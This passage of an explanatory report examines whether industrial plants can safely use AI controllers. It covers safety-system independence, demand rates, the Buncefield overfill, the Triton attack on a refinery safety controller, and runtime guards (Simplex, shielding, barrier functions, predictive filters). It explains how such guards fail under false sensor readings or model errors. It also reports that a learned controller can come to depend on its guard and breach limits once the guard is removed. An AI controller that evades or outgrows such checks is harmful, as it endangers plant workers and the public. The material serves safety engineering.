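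- A protective action that runs in the control system may count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which is a PFD of 0.1.
- If a control-system failure starts the event, only one protective action in that system may count. If something else starts it, two may count.

Marszal's example is a heater with liquid flowing through tubes in a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system might turn the burner down to a minimum flame, and might also sound an alarm so that an operator steps in. If a failed pump stopped the flow, both responses count as protection. If the flow-control loop failed, only one counts, probably the alarm, because the response that turns down the burner is likely to use the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

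An AI that sets valve positions through a distributed control system (DCS) would presumably count as part of the control system that starts the hazardous event. If the owner programs limits on the AI's output into the same DCS and also relies on a DCS alarm, only one of these protections could count, and only for a tenfold reduction in risk. A standby controller doesn't change this, because the standard doesn't treat it as independent of the main one. The two share parts and firmware, and the standby takes over only if the system detects the failure.

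### More than one demand a year

The simple multiplication goes wrong when demands are frequent. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, takes a trip that fails once in 25 years and has a PFD of 0.02. With 100 demands a year, multiplying gives two accidents a year, which is impossible because an accident can't happen more often than the trip fails. For a trip without duplicate parts, the corrected formula is:

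H = λ·(1 − e^(−D·T/2))

H is how often an event gets past the trip, and D is how often a demand occurs, with time measured in years. When D is small, H is approximately D × PFD. As D grows, H levels off at λ. The table applies both methods to the vessel's trip, leaving out the relief valve.

| Demands | Simple multiplication | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | Once in 1,140 years | Once in 1,170 years |
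| One a year | Once in 114 years | Once in 145 years |
| One a month | Once in 9.5 years | Once in 57 years |
| One a week | Once in 2.2 years | Once in 57 years |

This result supports the case for relying on the SIS. Between the first and last rows, demands rise 520-fold, but the pressure gets past the trip only about 20 times as often. An owner who can't predict a learned controller's behaviour could assume that it causes demands all the time, and design a trip good enough for that case.

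Older plants would bear most of the cost of that design. To keep the vessel as safe as it was when the trip faced one demand in ten years, the trip's failure rate would have to fall from 2 to just under 0.1 per million hours, which is SIL 3. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, SIL 3 functions need enough duplicate equipment to keep working after one device fails. A plant with only one sensor and one valve would have to install more of both.

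More frequent testing is a poor substitute. Using the PFD method, Lundteigen and colleagues calculated that keeping the accident rate constant would take about four tests a year for two demands and 36 for 20. They call such frequent testing unrealistic and expect it to wear out the equipment. Real trips also cause wear, so a valve that slams shut every week may fail more often than the formula predicts. IEC 61511 permits either measure for frequent demands but gives no guidance on choosing between them.

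The standard sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal calls this a simplification, because what matters is whether technicians or real demands are more likely to find a fault first. A plant that tests its trips every four years already has a problem with one demand every two years. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) found that the PFD method still works between the extremes but becomes very pessimistic.

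Frequent demands seem to be rare, though it isn't clear how rare. Marszal says that more than 99.9% of safety functions in the process industry are low-demand. King collected figures for 273 functions and found that eight, or about 3%, were high-demand. One oil and gas team expected few demands on a pressure trip until experienced operators estimated 22 a year. Even without AI, an owner may have to ask the operators or count past trips to learn the real rate.

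### A demand rate for a learned controller

The usual figure of 0.1 demands a year is the lowest rate an owner may assume for an ordinary control loop without designing it as safety equipment. It isn't evidence that any new controller, including a learned one, is that good. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal calls the figure very pessimistic for conventional hardware, but he accepts it partly because people can change control loops without formal review. Learned controllers have no industry-wide record comparable to that of conventional hardware.

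An owner could try to build up such a record. If the true rate is D demands a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−D·t), which is 5% when D·t equals 3. An owner whose controller runs for t years without a demand can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/t. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a demand. ENEOS's four years without a problem at Yokkaichi would support a limit of 0.75 a year, if "without a problem" means that the AI caused no demands at all.

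The calculation also requires the controller and the plant to stay the same. Retraining the model restarts the count, and replacing a pump might too. Ten plants running the same controller could collect 30 years of experience in three years, but if each plant trains the controller on its own equipment, they aren't really running the same one. A simulator can run thousands of years of operation overnight, but only with the faults its builders thought to include.

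Advocates of tight integration can reply that the AI may cause fewer demands on the safety system than the people or control loops it replaces. That is plausible where operators used to adjust valves by hand all day. However, an optimiser that saves money by running closer to a limit can cause more demands even when it works as designed.

Counting alarms gives an earlier warning than counting trips. Suppose the vessel's pressure has reached the 12-bar alarm 20 times for each time it reached the 13-bar trip. A rate of 0.1 demands a year then corresponds to two alarms a year, and the operators would notice within months if the AI raised that to ten alarms a year. Counting alarms doesn't prove that the demand rate is acceptable, because the pressure might rise from normal to 13 bar faster under a new controller than it did under the old one.

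If nobody can justify a low rate, the owner can't just keep adding safety trips to compensate. According to Kenexis, the standard requires owners to reconsider the whole application if they need the safety systems and the control system together to reduce risk more than 10,000-fold.

### Two failed protections at Buncefield

To limit common-cause failures, IEC 61511 bars a safety instrumented system (SIS) from using a control-system device whose failure could both create a demand on the SIS and disable the trip, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable (quoted in HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*). The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had separate devices for control and safety, but both failed on the same night. *Buncefield*, by the UK regulators for major accident hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), explains how.

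On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to fill Tank 912 with petrol. At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge that supervisors used to follow the level stuck. Its three alarms depended on the same reading, so they stayed silent. An independent switch higher up should have closed the pipeline valves, but it also failed. Petrol started to overflow at about 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded just after 6:00, injuring over 40 people but killing no one, and started a fire that lasted five days.

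The switch had a test lever. After each test, a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position, or it could drop and disable the switch. The supplier hadn't made this clear. The installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off.

The PFD formula fails in a case like this because it assumes that tests only find faults, and here the test procedure caused one. If technicians leave a switch disabled after one test in 20, its PFD is at least 0.05 even if the hardware is perfect, and testing more often doesn't lower it.

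The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Staff sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and didn't always record the fault. The contractor that maintained the gauge had also installed the switch, so the same people looked after both devices even though they were separate. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that each device's problems made the depot depend more on the other, since the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often disabled.

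A learned controller that relied on the stuck gauge could have made the same mistake. A program that compared the inflow with the level could have raised an alarm. The regulators note that later versions of the gauging system had this feature, so it didn't require AI. But the supervisors had no flow readings for the pipeline filling the tank, and they didn't know that its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

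Five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. A task group of regulators and industry suggested using LOPA to set the reliability of overfill protection, as HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* explains. LOPA gives owners a consistent method, but an analysis of Tank 912 would have been badly wrong if the analysts had taken the switch's probability of failure on demand from a catalogue.

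### The Triton attack on a safety controller

Calculations of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) treat failures as random. An intruder who controls both the process control system and the safety system can raise the pressure and disable the trip at the same time, so multiplying the probabilities of those two events makes no sense.

The US Department of Justice alleges that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others broke into a foreign refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed malware called Triton on a safety system made by Schneider Electric. Hart Energy reports that the British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia, and that earlier accounts identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex. According to the FBI, the malware was designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely. US officials told Fortune (2022) that a failure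 in the refinery's sulphur handling could cause an explosion.

The attack caused no explosion, but SecurityWeek reports that the indictment describes two emergency shutdowns. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the safety system shut the plant down safely when a check of its code failed, and that the investigation afterwards uncovered the malware. The case offers some support for relying on such a system, since this one responded to tampering by going to a safe state. But the attackers had reached the system that was supposed to work when everything else failed, and the refinery found out only because their change failed the check.

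The case didn't involve AI, and plants without AI can have the same weakness. A learned controller makes it worse if its server gives intruders a new way to reach the safety system. This is a particular concern in the integrated systems that NIST describes, where the control and safety systems communicate. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires owners to assess the security of a safety instrumented system, but many older systems predate it. On the vessel, only the mechanical relief valve can't be reached over a network.

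### Harms that no trip detects

An independent safety system trips only when a sensor reading crosses a limit, and the trip helps only if stopping the process makes things safer. A learned controller can do serious damage when neither condition holds.

Suppose an AI saves fuel by taking more heat out of a furnace's exhaust gas. If the fuel contains sulphur, acid can condense on the cooler metal and corrode it. A 6-millimetre wall that needs replacing at 3 millimetres lasts 30 years if it loses 0.1 millimetres a year, but only six years if it loses 0.5. The pressure and temperature stay normal the whole time. Inspectors who planned around the old rate may come every ten years and find the damage too late. The owner would need to measure the wall more often after any change that affects corrosion.

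Wear can build up in the same way. The controller on the three-tank rig could move its valve every two seconds, or up to 43,200 times a day. Valve seals that last a million movements could wear out in just over three weeks. If the trip uses the same valve to stop the flow, the wear also raises the trip's PFD. Developers who anticipate this can limit the number of movements or penalise them in the reward.

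At a waterworks, a shutdown may be dangerous. An AI that saves chemicals might add enough chlorine to meet the limit where the water leaves the works, but not enough to protect it at the far end of the pipes. Laboratory tests for bacteria usually take about a day, so people may drink the water before the results arrive. An online chlorine sensor can react sooner, but stopping the pumps cuts off supplies to homes and hospitals, and low pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. An automatic shutdown can't do much good unless operators have stored water or another source.

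A safety trip also responds only to conditions at its own site. Suppose 500 buildings use the same cooling AI, and each cuts its demand by 1 megawatt when the price of electricity rises. The grid loses 500 megawatts of demand within minutes and may get it back as suddenly when the price falls. Every building stays within its own limits, so no building's safety system trips. If the change disturbs the grid badly enough, protective equipment may disconnect generators to save them from damage, which leaves less power available. Preventing this requires limits on how many sites respond together, which no single plant owner can set.

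A safe shutdown can be expensive. After a trip, operators of a fired heater have to clear gas from the firebox and relight the burners, and may also have to restart a distillation column. Marszal says that some companies delay the trip to avoid this, since the tubes can often survive without flow for minutes or longer. If an AI trips the heater once a month and each restart takes two days, the plant loses 24 days of production a year.

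At the Buncefield fuel depot, a shortage of storage space sometimes led supervisors to let petrol rise past the high-level alarms. An AI that causes frequent shutdowns could similarly put pressure on staff to delay or bypass safety trips, weakening the protection that was supposed to make its mistakes harmless. An owner can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how many trips the AI may cause before the plant goes back to its old controls.

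## Whether software guards can keep a learned controller safe

Because every trip interrupts production, an owner wants a way to correct an AI's mistakes while the plant keeps running. A *runtime guard* is conventional software that checks each output of a learned component during operation and passes, alters or rejects it. A penalty in the AI's reward can't replace such a guard because, as Bloor and colleagues point out, process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, during training as well as in use.

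The simplest guard limits each valve to a fixed range, but that range doesn't change with the state of the plant. An inflow that is harmless in an empty tank can overflow a full one. Simplex, shielding, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters all take the state into account, and one tank is enough to show how they differ.

This tank is larger than the earlier one, with a floor area of 10 square metres, and it overflows at 4 metres. The level is steady at 3.5 metres, with 0.02 cubic metres of water entering and leaving every second. The AI's next command would raise the inflow to 0.10 cubic metres a second. The level would then rise by (0.10 − 0.02) / 10 = 0.008 metres a second, and the tank would overflow after about a minute. The inlet valve opens at once but takes 60 seconds to respond to a command to close.

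### Switching to a simpler controller

Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when engineers build it in several different ways. He proposed using a simple, reliable program to control the risks of a complex one. The design is known as the *Simplex architecture*, and engineers first used it to test new controllers and to update running systems safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

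- a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe
- a simple *fallback controller* that engineers trust
- a monitor that decides which of the two runs the process.

The monitor predicts where the AI's command would take the system. It doesn't judge whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) proposes carrying out any command that leaves the system within the range that the simple controller can keep stable, and rejecting the rest. In his example, the Boeing 777 has complex normal flight-control software and a second controller that uses the well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the older design can handle.

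On the tank, the fallback controller is a rule that closes the inlet valve. The level keeps rising for 60 seconds after the order:

(0.10 − 0.02) × 60 / 10 = 0.48 metres

The monitor therefore has to take over from the AI by the time the level reaches 3.52 metres. If it passes the AI's request at 3.5 metres, it has to take over within 2.5 seconds. A monitor that checks the level every five seconds may miss that deadline, so it has to reject the request at 3.5 metres.

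A better fallback gives the AI more freedom. If the valve closed within 10 seconds, the monitor could wait until 3.92 metres. The AI can also operate only in states from which engineers have proved that the fallback recovers, and a cautious proof may leave out many safe states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem for mobile robots. They prepare several fallback controllers and work out during operation which states are safe for each one. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

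BCOOLER, the AI in the two commercial cooling trials, had a similar fallback in the plants' ordinary control rules.

### Blocking actions that break a rule

*Shielding* begins with a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level stays below 100 litres at every step. Engineers also supply a coarse model that lists how the plant might respond to each action.

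Software then checks each action the controller could take against every series of plant responses the model allows. If any series would leave the controller no way to obey the rule, the shield blocks that action.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as an example. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The game has 602 states, so even a small controller could store the results as a table.

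On the larger tank, engineers might decide that the outflow can stop without warning. An inflow of 0.10 would then add 0.60 metres while the valve closes, so the shield blocks the request above 3.4 metres. The AI can avoid a complete refusal by sending a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. If the AI's second choice is an inflow of 0.05, the level can rise by at most 0.30 metres while the valve closes, so the shield allows it.

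Shielding's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the AI has learned, but it no longer holds if something happens that the shield's model of the plant rules out.

Rules can also conflict. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a mine pump that has to run when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The original rules assume that the two never happen together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules. The paper compares shields that drop the pumping rule, drop the methane rule or let the AI's action through, and proposes software that repairs the rules during operation. Automatic repair may keep the pump working, but the new rules take effect before anyone has reviewed them. For a hazard like methane, an owner should decide in advance which rule takes priority.

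### Slowing down near a limit

A *control barrier function* measures how far a process is from its limit. For the tank, it can be the remaining height, h = 4 − level. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that an action has to meet. In its simplest form, it is:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. The constant α is the *gain*. With a gain of 0.01 per second, the highest inflow that the filter permits at 3.5 metres is:

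0.02 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.07 cubic metres a second

The filter picks the permitted value closest to the AI's request, so it cuts the request from 0.10 to 0.07. At 3.2 metres it would pass the whole request, at 3.9 metres it would allow 0.03, and at 4 metres it would allow no more water in than flows out.

Raising the level from 3.5 to 3.9 metres takes 161 seconds with the filter, compared with 50 seconds at the inflow the AI commands. A higher gain would shorten the wait but leave less room for error. Jäger and colleagues also warn that safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching, which would wear out a valve.

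The calculation assumes that the valve responds immediately. With the 60-second delay, the same filter lets the tank overflow if the AI keeps requesting 0.10. The filter starts cutting the request at 3.2 metres, but each cut takes effect a minute late, and about 0.9 cubic metres spill before the inflow matches the outflow. Halving the gain to 0.005 prevents the spill, but the filter then starts cutting the request at 2.4 metres.

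Ames and colleagues describe a better remedy for equipment with limited power to act: measuring the margin along a backup manoeuvre. At 3.5 metres with an inflow of 0.10, the level would still rise to 3.98 metres if the valve were closed, so the margin below the 4-metre limit is 2 centimetres rather than 50.

If noise or a modelling error pushes the process past its limit, the barrier condition drives it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to plants that differ from their model. Driving the process back helps when the limit is a temperature set a few degrees below the point of damage, but it doesn't recover water that has already overflowed a tank.

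### Keeping a way back

A *predictive safety filter* looks further ahead. It passes an action only if it can find a plan that keeps the process within its limits and ends in a set of states known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe these steps:

1. The filter uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of the AI's action.
2. It searches for a series of later actions that leads to a safe state.
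3. If it finds one, it passes the AI's action. Otherwise, it chooses the nearest action from which a safe route exists.
4. If it can't find any new plan, it carries on with the last one it found.

Suppose the filter on the tank makes a decision every 10 seconds, and its safe state is a closed valve with the level below 4 metres. Ten seconds at an inflow of 0.10, plus the 60 seconds the valve takes to close, would raise the level from 3.50 to 4.06 metres. The filter therefore reduces the inflow to about 0.09, which would raise the level to only 3.99 metres in the same time. Ten seconds later, the level is 3.57 metres, and the filter begins to close the valve because after another 10 seconds at 0.09 it would be too late to close it before the level reached 4 metres.

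Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow for an uncertain model. They surround the predicted path with a band that widens over time, and the real process stays inside it with a probability that the owner chooses. If the inflow forecast could be wrong by 0.01, the level could be 7 centimetres higher than predicted after 70 seconds, so the filter would pass only about 0.08.

They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum. Three years later, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warned that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They proposed a second calculation that steers the process back to states where the original filter works. This calculation always has a solution because it can exceed a limit at a penalty.

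| Design | Response at 3.5 m to a request for 0.10 | What engineers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Passes it, then switches by 3.52 m | A fallback controller and the states it can recover from |
| Shielding | Blocks it and passes 0.05 | A formal rule and a list of possible plant responses |
| Barrier function | Cuts it to 0.07 | A margin and a formula for how fast it changes |
| Predictive filter | Cuts it to about 0.09 | A model, a set of safe states and a computer that can plan in time |

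The responses don't show which designs are more cautious, because the examples use different assumptions. For instance, the shield accounts for a sudden loss of outflow, while the barrier calculation ignores the valve's delay.

None of the guards requires information about how the AI reached its decision, so they can check a person's commands as well. Sha gives the example of a patient who controls a pump for painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the pump as a whole still has to be safe. An owner who installs a guard for an AI could also use it to catch operators' mistakes.

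### A false reading defeats all four

Suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 metres low. The real level is 3.5 metres, but the barrier filter receives a reading of 3.2 and passes the AI's whole request. After 98 seconds the water reaches the rim, but the sensor reads 3.7 metres and the guard's display shows 0.3 metres of room. The filter then permits an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second, while only 0.02 leaves through the outlet, so the tank spills 30 litres a second.

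The Simplex monitor also acts too late. It switches when the reading reaches 3.52 metres, but by then the real level is 3.82 metres, and the tank overflows about 22 seconds later. Shielding and predictive filters have the same weakness because their calculations start from the same false reading.

Comparing a tank's measured level with its inflow and outflow can expose a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield, but not a constant error of 0.3 metres. A sensor with that error still shows the right rate of change, so the comparison looks correct until the tank is already spilling. A second sensor of a different type would reveal the error earlier.

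The guarantees also depend on other assumptions:

- *The process model is accurate.* If a worn valve lets in 0.12 cubic metres a second instead of 0.10, the level rises by 0.60 metres while the valve closes. A Simplex monitor that switches at 3.52 metres is then 12 centimetres too late.
- *Disturbances stay within known bounds.* The same 12-centimetre error occurs if the outflow stops completely during that minute.
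- *The guard finishes its calculation in time.* If its computer stalls for 30 seconds at an inflow of 0.10, the level rises by 24 centimetres. A watchdog can detect the stall, but the valve still needs another minute to close.
- *The fallback works from the current state.* If the valve jams open, an order to close it does nothing.

Sha adds that a fault in the AI must not be able to corrupt the guard or the fallback. If all three run on one computer, an AI program that uses up the memory could stop the other two.

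An owner can allow for these errors with a wider margin. To cover both the low reading and a stopped outflow, the Simplex monitor would have to switch at 3.10 metres instead of 3.52, and the AI would lose 4.2 cubic metres of storage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests giving the learned controller authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. That could mean letting the AI fill the tank close to the rim only when two level sensors agree and a recent test has confirmed the valve's closing time.

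### What recent experiments measured

A test of a guard should measure both how often the process breaks a limit and how much the guard changes the controller's actions. Otherwise, a guard that always keeps the valve shut would get a perfect score. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both in simulations that include a four-tank system, using the share of steps that break a limit and the sum of the squared differences between the requested and applied actions.

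An AI can come to rely on its guard. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI learned to fly a four-rotor drone through a loop below a ceiling with a guard in place. When the researchers switched the guard off after training, the drone crossed the ceiling in every test run. The paper reports that a guard added only after training can also keep the drone safe, but an AI performs better if it has trained with one. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise say that a guard that corrects an AI's actions has to stay active after training. In a plant, a fault in the guard should therefore disconnect the AI too.

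Tests on a simulated car show why a safe fallback matters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested a filter that had learned which states were safe. It made violations much rarer but couldn't guarantee safety. Another filter, which simulated whether the car could still stop safely, had no violations because a stationary car is safe in this test. Many processes have no equivalent safe state. Stopping the inflow is safe for the tank, but stopping the cooling water to a reactor that produces heat may cause an accident.

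In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) tried to prove an AI safe before using it. They trained a neural network to heat and cool a simulated home, then calculated how sharply its output could change when its inputs changed, which let them draw conclusions about temperatures they hadn't tested. Their proof held with a margin of about 2°C. It addresses the complaint that nobody can test every combination of readings, but it covers only this version of the network and a model of this building.

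These experiments are stronger evidence for the guards' logic than for their reliability in a plant. The BCOOLER trials did use real equipment, but the cooling plants could tolerate small violations.

### A language model and a water tank

An experiment from July 2026 is closer to an industrial plant because it uses data from a water-treatment testbed. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, combine Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model, with TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts series of numbers. The system works in four steps:

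1. TimesFM forecasts a tank's level for the next 24 readings. A forecast above 1,000 millimetres counts as a breach and triggers a response.
2. The language model proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration.
3. Ordinary code rejects any proposal outside fixed limits, including one that would add water.
4. The code subtracts the drained water from the forecast and picks the proposal with the lowest peak. If no proposal improves the forecast, the system takes no action.

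Gopali and colleagues added artificial disturbances to the recorded data, such as a rise of 150 millimetres over 20 readings. In 15 trials, their system prevented five breaches. When they replaced TimesFM with other forecasting networks, the same procedure prevented four breaches with an LSTM and two with a TCN.

The code subtracted the drained water from the forecast without moving a valve, so "prevented" here means only that the forecast then stayed below 1,000 millimetres. The dataset has about one reading a second, so the fastest drain the system may choose, 60 millimetres per reading, would lower the level by a metre in about 17 seconds. The paper doesn't show that a real tank could drain that quickly.

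The comparison also depends on how many breaches each model forecasts:

| Forecasting model | Breaches forecast | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, with the language model | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

The LSTM version prevented every breach it forecast. A model that predicts more breaches has more chances to prevent one, even if some predictions are false alarms. In the tenth trial, for example, TimesFM forecast a peak of 1,119 millimetres and the LSTM forecast 957. It isn't possible to tell from the results which forecast was closer to the peak the level would have reached.

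Fifteen trials are too few to settle the matter. If they were a random sample, five successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%. The lead over the LSTM is a single trial. If the TimesFM and TCN versions were equally good, chance would split their seven successes five to two, or more unevenly, about 39% of the time. The paper's text also doesn't match its table of results. The text lists four successes against sudden spikes and two against gradual drift, but the table lists three and one, and only the table's numbers fit the total of five.

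Gopali and colleagues stress that the system never carried out a physically invalid action. They say that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank about to overflow, and that the forecast check stopped it. But the fixed rule against adding water would catch this mistake without a forecast, and the table records no such rejection in any trial. The system also called on the language model in only eight trials, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%.

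Each decision took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Gopali and colleagues consider this fast enough for most chemical and fluid processes, which is reasonable for a tank that takes an hour to fill. On the example tank, however, only 2.5 seconds pass between the AI's request at 3.5 metres and the latest safe moment to switch. An owner would have to include the delay in the guard's margin, but the experiment starts draining from the first forecast reading, as if the decision took no time.

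### Why a guard doesn't replace the safety system

A separate level switch that stopped the pump at 3.8 metres would have prevented the overflow that followed the false reading. The switch needs no model of the tank and doesn't use the guard's sensor or valve. A guard usually shares its sensors and valves, and often its computer, with the control system.

A second copy of the guard wouldn't solve this. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, notes that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls. Engineers defend against these faults by using differently designed systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor for similar reasons.

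A guard is still worth having because it reduces the number of demands on the safety instrumented system (SIS). Suppose an AI would otherwise cause 52 demands a year, 50 from its own bad choices and two from false readings. A guard that catches 99% of the bad choices but none of the false readings would leave 2.5 demands a year. Improving the guard to 99.9% would leave 2.05, so the owner would gain more from a second sensor.

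The owner can't claim the 99% in a layers-of-protection analysis either, because a guard in the ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

An owner could build a guard to the same standard as the SIS, with its own sensors, computer and valve. This is realistic for the tank's barrier check, which is one line of arithmetic, but much harder for a predictive filter that searches for a new plan every few seconds. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, give simplicity as a reason to keep safety and control apart. A trip can be crude because it rarely has to act, but a guard has to leave the AI enough freedom to be useful, and each refinement that adds freedom gives engineers more to verify.

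Staff will also want to adjust a guard whenever it holds back production. For example, they might raise the barrier filter's gain to fill the tank faster. If they raise it too far but a separate switch still stops the pump at 3.8 metres, the mistake causes a shutdown instead of a flood.

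## Whether human approval adds protection

An operator standing beside a tank can see the water near the rim even when a guard that relies on a faulty level sensor would let it overflow. The security agencies and others who want a human in the loop hope for a check like this, which doesn't depend on the software's own data. Whether the operator provides one depends on what she has to do, how much time she has, and what information she uses.

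### Three arrangements and the time each one leaves

A person can approve each of the AI's actions before it takes effect, or watch the AI and stop it if necessary. In the loosest arrangement, the person does other work until an alarm sounds. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) divides an operator's work in an abnormal situation into detecting the problem, finding its cause, planning a response and carrying it out. Each stage has typical errors, such as missing a critical alarm among many or misjudging the time left. The table applies these stages to an operator who oversees an AI.

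| Arrangement | Notice | Understand | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | One wrong proposal among many right ones | What the action would do to the plant as it is now | Reject it or enter a better one |
| Watches and can stop the AI | A problem that nothing may point out to her | Whether an unfamiliar move is a mistake | Switch off the AI and take over |
| Responds to an alarm | The alarm | What the plant and the AI were doing before it sounded | Find the cause and take over, perhaps by hand |

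In the preceding section's example, the AI's request would raise the tank's level from 3.5 metres to the 4-metre rim in about a minute, roughly as long as the inlet valve takes to respond to a close command. An operator who has to approve the request can study it for ten minutes, because nothing happens until she agrees. If she only watches, she has 2.5 seconds after the inflow rises to order the valve shut. If she is busy with another task and needs five minutes to act on an alarm, the level would rise 2.88 metres before the valve closed, so the alarm would have to sound at 1.12 metres to prevent an overflow, far below the tank's normal level.

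Approval loses this advantage when waiting is dangerous. Suppose the outflow stops while 0.02 cubic metres a second still enters the tank, and the AI correctly proposes closing the inlet valve. The tank will overflow unless the operator approves within just over three minutes.

If a distillation column's composition takes four hours to drift out of specification, there is time for all three arrangements. But mistakes are harder to trace in a slow process. If the AI adjusts the steam every five minutes and a bad adjustment affects the product two hours later, the operator has to look back through 24 more recent changes to find it.

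### What an operator can add

One argument for requiring human approval is that an operator may know things the model has no data about, such as that a crew is about to isolate a pump or that a certain sensor tends to stick.

Approval also gives someone a reason to ask what the AI intends. Timo Lindfors of Advania, an IT services firm, told the Finnish outlet ETN that owners of industrial networks want to know what an AI proposes to change, why, and at what risk. He thinks the AI should also present a plan for undoing the change. At many critical sites, a second expert may already have to check changes proposed by people, so requiring approval for an AI's changes extends an existing practice.

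The argument that human approval preserves operators' skill is weaker. An operator who reads the AI's proposals all day stays familiar with the plant, but accepting a valve setting gives her no practice in choosing one. For one decision in twenty, the owner could hide the AI's proposal until the operator has entered her own. That would keep her in practice and show how often she and the AI disagree.

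Approval also makes one person clearly responsible, which helps if she has the authority to refuse. It is unfair to hold her responsible if she had a few seconds to decide and no evidence except the AI's recommendation.

### Twelve minutes' warning at Port Arthur

AI can also give operators more time to respond. Honeywell (2025), which makes control systems, reported preliminary results from a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The software forecast five potential events in a delayed coking unit, which breaks heavy oil residues into lighter products and solid coke. The forecasts came an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

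Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) explains that the five events were dips in steam pressure, which could stop a steam-driven compressor and force a shutdown. With a warning, operators could turn off less important equipment first. The average warning time was within the target of 10 to 15 minutes, but the refinery's engineers think 15 to 25 would be better.

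These results leave out most of what an owner would need to judge the software:

- *False alarms.* If the software gave 50 warnings to catch five dips, operators would soon learn to ignore it.
- *Missed events.* Five correct forecasts are impressive if there were five dips, and poor if there were 20.
- *The shortest warning.* Four warnings of 14 minutes and one of 4 also average 12, but the short one might come too late.
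- *A comparison group.* Operators may have been able to keep the compressor running through some of the dips without a forecast.

Other accounts don't fill these gaps. Industry EMEA's *AI Assistant Predicts Industrial Alarms Before Occurrence* gives a warning time of only about 5 to 10 minutes for pilot projects at Chevron and TotalEnergies, perhaps because it covers different events. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* repeats Honeywell's figures and describes the work as still in its pilot phase. TotalEnergies could get better evidence by hiding the forecasts from operators in alternate weeks and comparing the number of compressor shutdowns with and without them.

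The pilot does support the argument about context. Frederic Robert, a senior engineer at TotalEnergies, said that the forecasts could improve if the model accounted for outside factors such as the weather. For another forecast in the pilot, he also mentioned equipment failures in connected units and current maintenance. Operators often already know about these conditions.

### Why people approve wrong advice

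The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the main objection to human oversight in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice as the automation improves, yet she still has to handle the situations that the designers couldn't. People are also bad at watching for rare faults. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people couldn't sustain efficient attention for hours.

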